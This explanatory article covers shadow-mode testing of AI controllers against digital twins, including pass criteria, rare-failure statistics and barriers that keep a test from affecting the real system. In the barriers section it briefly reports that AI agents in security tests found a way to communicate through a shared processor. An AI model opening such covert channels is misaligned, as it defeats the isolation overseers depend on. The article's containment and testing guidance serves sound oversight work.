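# Shadow-mode deployment: testing a digital twin and an AI controller against the real system without intervening

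## What a shadow run is and what it compares

A shadow run, or shadow-mode deployment, is a test in which an AI system receives live data from a real system, such as an airspace, hospital, power plant or road, and makes decisions about it in real time, but nobody carries out those decisions in the real system. The AI system under test is the candidate. The people or existing controller who stay in charge are the incumbent. For physical systems, the candidate's decisions usually take effect in a digital twin, a simulation of that particular system that is kept up to date with live data and can predict what the system will do next.

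In air traffic control, for example, live positions and flight data for a sector of airspace go to the human controllers and, over a one-way link, to a computer elsewhere. If two aircraft are converging, the AI agent on that computer might order one to descend, and its copy in the twin descends. The real aircraft stays at its level until a human controller, who has not seen the agent's order, gives an instruction, perhaps to turn instead. Project Bluebird, a British research project, planned a trial of this kind for 2026, Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Its agents had failed an initial test, according to CANSO, the trade body for air navigation companies.

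Organisations use shadow runs to decide whether to give the candidate control authority, meaning the power to act on the real system without someone else's approval.

### Model, shadow and twin

Engineers distinguish three kinds of digital copy by the direction in which data flow automatically. The scheme goes back to a literature review, *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018). *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (Barbie and Hasselbring, 2024) defines a digital model as a copy with no automatic data flow, so someone has to enter every change by hand. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the real system to the copy, so a change in the system changes the copy but never the reverse. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data flow automatically both ways, and the copy can act as a controller.

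Barbie and Hasselbring later built the whole series around a toy car that costs about €200 with its small computer, as they describe in *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024). The digital model is a simplified three-dimensional drawing of the car in a simulator, and it does not move when the real wheels turn. The set-up becomes a digital shadow when the car sends its motor and steering signals over WiFi and the drawing follows the car. It becomes a digital twin when the computer also sends commands that move the car.

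Usage outside this scheme is looser, and the main disagreement is over whether a copy is a twin or a shadow when people read its output and act on it. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), an American expert report, treats two-way interaction as central to a twin but allows the return path to run through a human, so a simulation that advises an operator can count as a twin. Marquardt, Cleophas and Morgan (2021), in *Indolence Is Fatal*, would call the same simulation a shadow because people decide on the interventions, whereas they say a twin can intervene itself. *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025) uses a stricter definition still, under which a shadow does not even support decisions. The international standard ISO/IEC 30173, quoted in nima's *What is a digital twin?*, requires only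 data connections that let the physical and digital states converge at a suitable rate, and does not mention control.

Much of what vendors and researchers call a twin is a shadow under the strict scheme. Barbie and Hasselbring judge that Amazon's and Microsoft's digital-twin platforms support only a shadow unless the customer writes extra code, and Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on full two-way twins. Some researchers choose a shadow deliberately. In *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows*, Asch, Garénaux Gruau and Bodin (2026) simulate networks of scientific computing centres. They consider it highly unlikely, for security reasons, that a twin could ever control those centres, so they model a shadow but still call it a "twin". This looser usage is also practical for shadow runs, where a "digital twin" is any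 simulation that live data keep matched to one real system, and a "digital shadow" is a twin whose data flow only one way.

A shadow run is a period of testing with a candidate, an incumbent and a rule that nothing the candidate or the twin produces may reach the real system. A digital shadow, despite the similar name, is a data arrangement. A factory can keep a digital shadow of its production line for years without testing any AI. Its managers may reasonably use the forecasts to reschedule work, but doing so during a shadow run would spoil the run, because the line would behave differently from how it would without the copy. A shadow run requires non-interference, which means that the real system behaves the same whether the run is on or off.

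A shadow run also does not require a digital shadow. *Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by nlathia, describes a team that trained text classifiers to decide when customers should receive an automatic answer. In shadow mode, the software ran the classifiers, logged their decisions and sent customers nothing. Staff then checked a sample of the logged decisions by hand. Within days, the team knew how many of the classifiers' positive decisions were right and how many of the true cases they had found. The team did not have to simulate customers, because a reviewer could judge each decision afterwards.

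### Two comparisons

A shadow run that includes a twin produces two sets of results, which reports on such tests can easily conflate. The first compares the twin's predictions with what the real system then does. The second compares the candidate controller's decisions with the incumbent's.

To compare predictions, engineers set the twin to the latest measured state, feed it the incumbent controller's actual commands, run it some way ahead, and check its forecast against the measurements when they arrive. The candidate controller plays no part in this comparison. Marquardt and colleagues showed what such a check can catch by simulating both a production line and its digital shadow, so that they could create a mismatch on purpose. When they removed a back-up workstation from the "real" line without updating the shadow, the average gap between the two queue lengths at that stage rose from under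 2% to more than 65%. It fell below 2% again after a late correction.

For the comparison of decisions, the candidate and the incumbent face the same situation and each choose. As long as they choose alike, the real record contains the consequences of both. At the moment they differ, the fork point, the record starts to hold only the consequences of the incumbent's choice, and the candidate's have to come from the twin or from an expert's judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple score for a learned policy that proposes actions in a communications network while the existing controller ignores them:

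Δ = Ĉ(s, a_candidate) − Ĉ(s, a_incumbent)

Here, s is the state of the network, a is an action, and Ĉ is a calibrated predictor of cost. A positive Δ means the predictor rates the candidate's action as riskier than the one the controller took.

The same predictor estimates the cost of the incumbent's action and the cost of the candidate's, and Δ is the difference between them. Measurements can directly check only the first estimate, because only the incumbent's action was carried out. The second depends on what the predictor has learned from similar actions in similar states. If the predictor overstates both costs by the same amount, the error cancels. If it is wrong only about actions that the incumbent avoids, the whole error goes into Δ, and weeks of accurate forecasts under the incumbent's control will not reveal it.

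### Why passing one says little about the other

A twin can fail to support decisions even without that gap in the data. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of two twins of a diabetes patient, which doctors might use to choose between high, low and adaptive insulin plans. The best plan keeps blood glucose in the healthy range longest. The twin with the smaller prediction error ranks the adaptive plan last, although it is the best, while the twin with the larger error ranks the plans correctly. This happens because the ranking depends on whether glucose falls inside the healthy range. Suppose the range ends at 180 and the true level under the adaptive plan is 175. A twin that predicts 183 is off by 8 but puts the patient outside the range, while one that predicts 150 is off by 25 but puts the patient inside it.

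Amad and van der Schaar also prove that if no model in a family can represent the real system exactly, as is the case for nearly every practical twin, the one with the smallest one-step prediction error will rank some set of policies wrongly under some way of scoring them. Those policies may not be ones anybody would consider, but Amad and van der Schaar's experiments suggest that the problem is common enough to matter. On a set of simulated control tasks, training the twin partly on ranking policies correctly cut the loss from choosing the wrong policy by more than half, while mean squared prediction error rose by 17%. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not make a model suitable for decisions.

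In a subtler case, Marquardt and colleagues gave one workstation in their "real" line two alternating speeds, as if two workers of different skill took turns, while the shadow assumed a different spread of speeds with the same average. Queue lengths in the two did not differ significantly, though only just (p = 0.051). They warn that aggregate measures can miss such a mismatch and mislead anyone who then uses the simulation to predict the effect of a change.

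A good score in the decision comparison doesn't show whether the twin is accurate. A candidate that copied the incumbent perfectly would never reach a fork point, so it would score perfectly with a good twin, a bad one or none.

A close match between the candidate's decisions and the actions actually taken would not tell us much about how well the candidate would perform in control. The clearest numbers come from research on self-driving cars, where developers score the same systems on how close their planned path comes to a human driver's and on how well they drive a simulated car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects both scores for seven systems. The system closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score, 37.72, and the best driver, with 65.89, was only fourth closest. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36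 (p = 0.43), while the seven pairs it lists give about −0.14, and neither value shows a reliable relation.

Wang and colleagues also looked at a score that ignores closeness to the human and checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with driving performance was 0.90. The most cautious system still ranked third on this score but only fifth at driving, where it lost points for going too slowly. Eight systems with scores taken from published papers are limited evidence, but this score tracked driving performance much better than closeness to the human did.

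The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives reasons for such disagreements that also apply in other fields. Scoring against a record tests the candidate only in situations that the expert's own choices led to. It often penalizes decisions that differ from the expert's but are equally valid. The other road users in the record also do not react to what the candidate would have done.

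### The alternatives

A shadow run is one of several ways to test a candidate before it has control. These methods differ mainly in which parts of the test are real.

| Test | What is real | What is simulated | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old records | Past data and the incumbent's past decisions | The effects of the candidate's decisions | Nobody in the system, apart from the privacy of people in the records |
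| Pure simulation | At most, the data behind the simulator | The system, its conditions and the candidate's effects on it | Nobody |
| Shadow run | Live data, the incumbent's decisions and their effects | The effects of the candidate's decisions | People in the system, who face only the incumbent's usual errors if non-interference holds |
| Advice to a human | Live data and the effects of any advice the human accepts | The forecasts behind the advice | People in the system, with a human to filter bad advice |
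| Limited control | The candidate's own actions within set limits | At most, forecasts that support them | People in the system, within those limits |

Unlike a replay, a shadow run tests the candidate under current conditions and in real time, so the candidate has to cope with late or missing data and still respond in time. It also exposes the candidate to conditions that nobody thought to include in a simulation. However, a shadow run can't rerun a difficult hour with different settings. That requires recorded data, and the rerun is then a replay.

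Moving from a shadow run to giving advice exposes people to the system's mistakes, even though the step looks small. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, unveiled an $875 million AI tool in September 2026 that recommends flight routes and schedules to traffic managers, who decide whether to follow them. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) quotes the developer's chief executive as saying that the machine never makes a decision. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the airports in the pilot project, still objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". Both have a point, since a human who can refuse a recommendation is a safeguard, but passengers will still fly the routes that the human accepts. Limited control goes further by letting the system make some decisions itself. For example, a company might let new software make the decisions for 5%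 of its traffic and raise the share as long as nothing breaks.

### Where the practice comes from

Digital twins and shadow runs have separate histories. Barbie and Hasselbring recount that NASA built at least two identical capsules for the Apollo missions of the late 1960s and kept one on Earth, where engineers tested changes before sending instructions to the astronauts. NASA dropped this practice for the Space Shuttle because of the cost. The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010, according to the National Academies.

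The shadow run developed from parallel running, in which an old and a new computer system do the same work side by side before the switchover. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes the present form: the current and candidate versions of a service both receive live requests, users get answers only from the current one, and a tool compares the two sets of answers. Diffy, a comparison tool from Twitter, is based on the assumption that two versions are equivalent if they give similar answers to a large and varied enough set of requests. This works for a rewrite that should not change the service's behavior, but it fits an AI candidate badly because people usually want the candidate to make better decisions than the current system, so any difference may be an error or an improvement.

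The term has had an official meaning in aviation for some years. CORDIS's *Flight Information Exchange*, a call for demonstrations under the European air traffic research programme SESAR 2020, defines "shadow mode" as control centres processing all live traffic information without directly affecting air traffic. It contrasts this with a "live trial", which does affect traffic and therefore has to include all the safety and security work. Carmakers have adopted the method, running driving software in the background while a person drives. Hospitals call it a silent trial, in which a prediction model runs on current patients but the staff treating them do not see its output.

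## Deciding beforehand what the run must show and how long it must last

A shadow run can produce thousands of comparisons a day, and a team that hopes the candidate will pass can usually find some that look good. To guard against this, the team writes a plan before any live data arrive, stating what the run must show, under which conditions and for how long.

### From the intended use to the pass marks

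The plan starts with the intended use, meaning the specific job the candidate will get if it passes. "Proposing changes of level to a human controller in one sector" is specific enough to show who acts on the output, and so what an error could lead to, while "controlling air traffic" is too vague. The National Academies point out that the intended use and the human's role determine which data a twin needs, how often it needs them and how much uncertainty is acceptable. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out to show only that Project Bluebird's twin is accurate enough to train and test AI agents. Anyone using the twin in live operations would also have to argue for its safety.

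The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the twin and the candidate should work, in practice a set of limits that software can check. Keane and colleagues restrict their twin to civil flights in the upper airspace around London and leave out emergency, military and police aircraft. During a live run, software has to check continuously whether the incoming data stay within the limits and raise a warning when they arrive too late. Separate limits on each variable miss unusual combinations, because a common wind and a common altitude may rarely occur together. Keane and colleagues therefore suggest grouping past data into clusters and treating only the regions these clusters cover as inside the domain.

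*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the operating domain, which lists the conditions a system may meet, from the operational profile, which also gives the frequency of each condition. A failure rate has no clear meaning without a profile. If a candidate fails in 1% of foggy hours and never in clear weather, its overall rate depends on how much fog the run contained. Live data have an advantage over hand-picked test cases because they contain conditions in their natural proportions, at least for the weeks of the run.

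The plan should then name only a few quantities to judge, because a worthless candidate with a 1-in-20 chance of passing each measure by luck will pass one in 20 on average. For the twin, a natural choice is its error at a given look-ahead time, which is how far ahead it predicts before being reset to the latest measured state. For the candidate, it might be how often its decisions break a safety rule.

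Missed dangers and false alarms need separate counts. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They calculated how much further failure-free running would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. In one case, with about 900 billion failure-free decisions before the failure, the amount required was about a thousand times smaller when the analysis ignored the type of failure than when it separated the two types. With weaker prior evidence, no amount of failure-free running was enough. If the log does not record the type of each failure, the team may be unable to reconstruct it later.

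Each tolerance should be derived from the harm that an error would cause, rather than copied from an earlier project. Controllers in upper airspace usually keep aircraft at the same level at least 5 nautical miles apart. If the candidate controller aims for 8, the twin's forecast of the distance between two aircraft can be wrong by 3 miles before a pair that looked safe in the twin would be too close in reality. If both positions can be wrong in the worst direction, each may be off by at most 1.5 miles.

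The team can calculate the tolerable rate of bad decisions from the number of harmful events it could accept. If the candidate will make 10,000 decisions a year and one dangerous decision a year is the limit, the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000. A safeguard may allow the candidate a higher rate, but the two failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If each fails in 1 situation in 100, multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, which would be too low if the same fog defeats both. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the smaller of the two rates as the upper bound on how often both fail, which here is 1 in 100.

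A candidate can stay within tolerance and still do worse than the incumbent, so the plan also needs a baseline to beat. For a twin, this could be a crude forecast in which every aircraft keeps its present speed and direction. For the candidate, it is usually the incumbent's record under the same conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a rate of 3 would be better than the benchmark in San Francisco but worse in Phoenix.

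The pass mark accounts for both the tolerance and the uncertainty of the measurement. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a system passes if its measured failure rate is below the tolerable rate by more than the margin of error. A run can also end without a verdict. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) classifies results as "supported", "defeated" or "unresolved", and reports the estimate and its uncertainty with them. A short run without failures is often "unresolved".

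### Freezing the versions

A failure rate applies to only one version of a system. If engineers repair the candidate halfway through the run, the clean record from the first half describes the old version, which will not be deployed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testing the same version that the reliability claim covers. In a service built on a language model, the version includes the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing as well as the trained model, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). For a robot, changing how often it acts or how much of the past it sees also changes the system under test, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

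A frozen twin still receives data, and engineers keep resetting it to the real system's state as in normal operation, but they don't change its code or fitted parameters. Some twins re-estimate their own parameters as they run. For these, the team freezes the updating procedure, and the results apply to the twin together with that procedure.

A fair test needs data that had no influence on tuning. Suppose the twin's forecasts are 2 miles short on windy days in March, and an engineer adjusts the wind correction until they fit. The March error now mostly shows how well the correction fits March, including whatever was peculiar to that month, and the twin may do no better in April. The simplest arrangement is to tune for some weeks, freeze everything, and start counting the length of the run from zero.

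Tesla uses shadow mode mainly for tuning. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new neural network runs silently in customers' cars while more than 200 triggers detect signs that it is wrong. The network is retrained with the resulting data and returned to shadow mode. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but every cycle produces a new version, so miles without a detected error in successive cycles don't add up to one long test. Ullrich and colleagues say that moving from silent testing to real operation requires a safety argument, and that Tesla has given no further information on this.

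When a new version is unavoidable, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests reopening only the evidence that the change affects. Definitions and scoring rules can stay, but claims about the system's output need new evidence if the change is material. In a shadow run, a new candidate controller restarts the count of its decisions but leaves the twin's forecast record intact. A new twin restarts the forecast record and also invalidates any decision scores from the old twin. Some researchers think part of the old evidence can carry over, and Salako and Muhammad cite methods that allow this when there are grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. Such grounds are hard to find for a retrained neural network, which may improve on average but get worse in some rare situation.

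### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the candidate fails independently in a fraction p of all trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. By the same formula, the bound falls below 1 in 100 after 299 clean trials and below 1 in 1,000 after 2,995, as *R-BED* reports. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials.

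The candidate that makes 10,000 decisions a year needs three years to complete 30,000 trials. To show that something happens no more than once a year on average, a team needs about three years of operation at the normal pace without seeing it happen, however many decisions each year contains.

A rule of no failures also rejects many good candidates. One that fails on average once in 20,000 trials has half the allowed failure rate, but it would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. The team can allow a few failures if it makes the run longer.

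| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 95% bound of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a candidate twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% |

### Why repeated readings count for less

These numbers assume independent trials, and successive readings from a live system are usually not independent. In the airspace Keane and colleagues studied, radar data arrive every 6 seconds, so one continuous series produces 14,400 readings a day and would reach 30,000 in just over two days. But if the twin places an aircraft 2 miles too far north, its error will almost certainly still be about 2 miles six seconds later, so the new reading adds very little information.

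Let r be the correlation between the errors at neighbouring readings, and suppose it fades steadily with distance, to r² between readings two steps apart and r³ between readings three steps apart. The average of n such readings is then about as uncertain as the average of this many independent ones:

effective n = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With 14,400 readings a day and r = 0.98, this gives 14,400 × 0.02/1.98, or about 145 independent readings a day, one every ten minutes. Collecting 30,000 of them takes about 206 days. A company that releases a new version every month would collect only about 4,400 before the count restarted, enough for a bound of roughly 1 in 1,450.

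The formula holds for averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures. It also leaves out errors that several aircraft share, such as a wrong wind forecast that shifts every prediction in the sector. Counting episodes is often safer. For example, each pair of converging aircraft can count once, however many readings the encounter produced.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's classic RAND report, estimates how far driverless cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within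 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

The same report gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and about 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to bound a rate at that level. A shadow run of some months can likewise put a useful upper limit on the rate of errors that happen every day or every week, but it can rarely do so for a catastrophe expected once in decades, unless thousands of copies of the system run at the same time.

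Waymo has since come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, though its cars were in control and not in shadow mode. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the human benchmark, or about 3 instead of 58. For more common crashes, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. These results are strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also refines its system continually, so the miles were not all driven by the same version.

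### Where the specialists disagree

Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic is not seriously disputed. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says their conclusion is right if accident-free distance is the only evidence. The disagreement is about what other evidence should count.

One way to reduce the testing needed is to use what engineers already know. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor only has to make a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 1 in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference then takes the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement and updates it with the test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* finds that strong prior confidence could bring the necessary mileage down to a feasible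 level. However, the 80% needs its own justification. If it rests on an impression of good engineering, the method makes the claim look better supported than it is.

A longer clean record always raises confidence in the simple formula, but not in Salako and Muhammad's model, which lets the assessor doubt that successive trials are independent. In that model, confidence rises at first and then falls, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that conditions stayed easy throughout, and a poor system could also have got through it. The more strongly the assessor doubts independence, the lower the confidence. An earlier paper, Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also has assessors state how confident they are that outcomes depend on one another. Because easy conditions can produce a long clean record, there is reason to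 record how varied the conditions were in a shadow run as well as how long it lasted.

Other researchers would search for failures instead of waiting for them. The National Academies call plain random sampling extremely inefficient for low-probability events. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with symbolic analysis, which reasons mathematically about a program's possible inputs. This helps most when failures are rare but concentrated in particular kinds of input. Carmakers often prefer testing difficult scenarios chosen in advance to driving ordinary miles, but Zhao and colleagues argue that neither always works better. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. A search could find many such faults, but repairing them would hardly make the system safer. They also say that scenario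 testing has no settled rule for when to stop and no accepted estimate of the remaining risk.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which bounds the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts, warns that such bounds hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test. The 3/n rule has the same limitation, but it is still the best starting point for a shadow run because its main assumptions, that trials are independent and the system doesn't change, are few and easy to state. Scenarios the team chooses can add evidence about particular dangers, but the team should report them separately because they don't occur at their natural frequency.

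### Seasons and rare conditions

A run of 206 days is long enough for the arithmetic but too short to include every season. A longer run may not help with conditions that don't occur at the site. In an earlier version of its safety page, Waymo noted that its cities had no notable snowfall, so neither its data nor the human benchmark covered snow. Late-night driving, which has more crashes, is another gap, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages and are not broken down by hour.

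Rare conditions also yield few effective readings. If there is fog 2% of the time, a whole year of the readings described above contains only about 1,060 effective ones in fog. With no failures among them, the bound for fog is about 1 in 350, while the overall bound could be about 1 in 17,700. Because the overall bound hides this difference, the plan should list in advance the conditions that need their own count and set a minimum for each. If the run doesn't reach a minimum, the team can extend it or remove the condition from the operating domain, so that the candidate is not permitted to act in it. The team can also test the condition in simulation, but that provides a different kind of evidence.

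### Stopping early

Some reasons for stopping need no statistics. If the shadow run starts to affect the real system, the team should end it at once. If the candidate has already had more failures than the plan allows, it can't pass, and the only reason to continue is to learn from it.

Stopping early because the results look good is riskier, and so is extending a run because they look bad. Suppose the plan requires 30,000 clean trials, one failure occurs, and the team decides to extend the run to 47,400 trials and allow that one failure. Either plan alone would give a candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a 5% chance of passing. But extending the run after a failure gives that candidate a second chance, which raises its overall chance of passing to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

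Sequential tests solve this by fixing beforehand either the times of the interim checks or a rule for checking continuously, and by making the pass marks stricter to compensate. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot controllers that needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability. The saving is smaller when no failures are allowed, because even a perfect candidate has to complete the 30,000 trials.

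### The assurance case

Safety engineers keep all these decisions together in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Keane and colleagues, who are building one for their airspace twin, describe the usual parts. The top-level goal claim is a statement such as "the system is sufficiently safe for its use case". The context defines the system, its users and its environment, including the intended use and the operating domain. Strategies divide the argument into strands, for instance one for the twin and one for the candidate. Each strand contains smaller claims about specific properties, with evidence for each. The case also includes the assumptions made and the reasons for choosing a particular measure or threshold.

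Writing the case before the run exposes gaps while there is still time to fill them. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that their twin meets its goal. They describe the unfinished case as a map of the evidence they must produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet. Such a map makes it easy to spot claims with no planned evidence, as well as measurements that support no claim and can be dropped.

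An assurance case can still be wrong, and a tidy structure may make a weak argument look better than it is. Waymo judges readiness by a safety case, treats its crash record as later confirmation, and has a separate procedure for checking the case. According to Ullrich and colleagues, reviewers ask from the top down whether the arguments and acceptance criteria are reasonable, and from the bottom up whether the evidence is trustworthy and representative. In the case for a shadow run, the assumption that most needs such a check is that the trials are independent. If they are not, the 30,000 readings may be equivalent to only about 300 independent ones, and the bound is then 1 in 100.

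## Building an observer that cannot act on the real system

Every count in the plan relies on the assumption that the incumbent's record would be the same without the shadow run. To check that assumption, engineers need a testable definition of non-interference.

### What non-interference means

The term comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, set out what it means for a shared computer to keep the secrets of users with security clearance from everyone else. They treated the computer as a machine that receives commands and shows outputs. Take any sequence of commands w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of the cleared users. The cleared users do not interfere with the others if, for every w:

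what the others see after w = what the others see after purge(w)

SRI, the American research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, gives a more general definition, in which one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later observes.

The definition is stricter than a set of access rules. Suppose a cleared user saves a secret file and an uncleared user then gets the message "disk full". The uncleared user can't open the file, and nobody has broken an access rule, but the cleared user's action caused the message, so there is interference. Purdue University's lecture *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* points out that the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of access rules for computers that hold secrets at several levels, describes controls that block forbidden flows of information but does not define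 what it means for no such flow to exist.

In a shadow run, the candidate, the twin and the equipment that feeds them take the place of the cleared users. The real system, including the incumbent, takes the place of everyone else. Data may flow freely from the real system to the twin. However, the 1982 definition compares exact outputs, which works for a machine that always responds to the same commands in the same way. No two days in an airspace or a hospital are alike, so the condition for a shadow run compares probabilities:

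P(Y | run on, C) = P(Y | run off, C)

Y is everything the real system does and when it does it, and C is outside conditions such as weather and demand. Timing is part of Y because a valve that opens to the right position half a second late has behaved differently.

No team can demonstrate exact equality, so the plan has to name a few quantities and the largest acceptable change in each. The condition is also weaker than the 1982 definition because it allows leaks that leave every probability unchanged, such as one that only swaps which of two identical lorries leaves a depot first. Statistics can't reveal such a leak, so the team also has to test the barriers directly.

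### Channels and barriers

The most obvious channel is a command path, meaning any route by which the real system could accept a message from the candidate's side as an instruction. Examples are the control network, a remote maintenance login, and a database from which the real controller reads its target values. The strongest barrier is a one-way hardware link, often an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the real system's end and only a receiver at the other. Because the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again, the sender has to number its messages and repeat the important ones. Ordinary network software, which relies on replies, also needs adapting.

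Read-only credentials are much cheaper. They let the candidate read data but not change it, provided that every permission is set correctly and the software enforcing them has no exploitable fault. They don't limit how much the candidate reads, and one heavy query can slow a database for everyone.

The same problem arises wherever the two sides share a processor, disk or network connection. A twin that keeps detailed logs may fill the disk that the real controller needs. Separate machines prevent this, but the organisation has to buy and maintain them. Shared hardware can also carry messages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that AI agents in OpenAI's security tests found a way to communicate through a processor they shared.

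Measurement can disturb the real system too, especially if the equipment is old. Some industrial controllers answer requests for data in the same processing cycle that runs the machine, so every extra request takes time away from control. Some stop working when they receive an unexpected kind of message. It is safer to copy data that the system already sends, for example with a splitter on a network cable, or to read from the plant's existing archive. But the twin then gets only the quantities the plant already records, and only as often as it records them.

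Design documents can fill part of that gap. *Towards Situational Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Suhail, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a twin of a car assembly line built from specifications such as device settings, network addresses and control logic. Such documents reduce the need for live queries, but they can't reveal that a sensor has drifted since the factory calibrated it. Suhail and colleagues also want to send safety and security rules back to the physical plant after testing them in the twin, which would have to wait until the shadow run ends.

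The candidate can also affect the real system through side effects, such as sending a message, placing an order, writing to a shared database or using up a daily request quota that the incumbent needs. A separate account protects the quota but means paying for another licence. Messages, orders and database writes need stand-ins, which are programs that reply to the candidate as the real service would without carrying out its requests.

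A shadow run can delay the real system even if it sends that system nothing. If the software that copies incoming requests waits for the candidate to accept each copy, a slow candidate delays the incumbent. The copying software should instead put each copy in a buffer, move on at once, and discard copies when the buffer is full. The candidate then loses data mainly at the busiest moments, which are often the ones the team most wants to test.

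None of these barriers stops influence through people, such as staff who catch sight of the candidate's decisions and act on them.

### A control loop with a 100 ms deadline

Small delays can matter a great deal. Suppose a controller reads its sensors, calculates and sends a command ten times a second, so each cycle has to finish within 100 ms. If a cycle is late, the machine repeats the previous command. If cycle times are normally distributed with a mean of 80 ms and a standard deviation of 5 ms, the deadline is four standard deviations above the mean, and the controller misses it about once in 31,600 cycles, or 27 times a day.

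Now the team connects a probe that takes up 4 ms of the controller's time in every cycle. The average rises by only 5%, to 84 ms, which is still 16 ms below the deadline. But the deadline is now 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the controller misses it about 594 times a day, 22 times as often as before.

| Added delay per cycle | Average cycle time | Missed deadlines per day |
|---|---|---|
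| None | 80 ms | 27 |
| 0.11 ms | 80.11 ms | 30 |
| 1 ms | 81 ms | 63 |
| 4 ms | 84 ms | 594 |

If the plan allows 10% more missed deadlines, the average can rise by only about 0.11 ms. Real cycle times often include more extreme delays than a normal distribution predicts, so the team should also count missed deadlines directly.

### Checking the barriers

To find such effects, the team switches the shadow run on and off in alternating blocks and compares the real system's timing and outcomes. The probe has to be disconnected during the off blocks too, because otherwise it affects both kinds of block and the comparison misses its effect. The team should also choose at random which block of each pair has the run on, so that the run doesn't always coincide with a regular event such as a backup every second hour.

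In the example, suppose each block lasts an hour. The plant's workload changes during the day, so block averages vary even without a shadow run, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.3 ms. After one day, with 12 blocks on and 12 off, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.12 ms (0.3 × √(2/12)). If the measured difference is 0.02 ms, the 95% upper bound is about 0.22 ms, twice the tolerance, so the result is unresolved. After two weeks, the same difference gives an upper bound of about 0.07 ms, which is within the tolerance. A team that only looked for a significant difference would have passed the barrier on the first day, because the difference was far from significant, but the test was then too weak to detect much.

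Counts of missed deadlines are less sensitive. Over the two weeks, the controller would miss about 190 deadlines in the off blocks, give or take 14, so 19 more in the on blocks could easily be chance. But a large effect shows up quickly. With the 4 ms probe, the controller would miss about 25 deadlines an hour instead of one.

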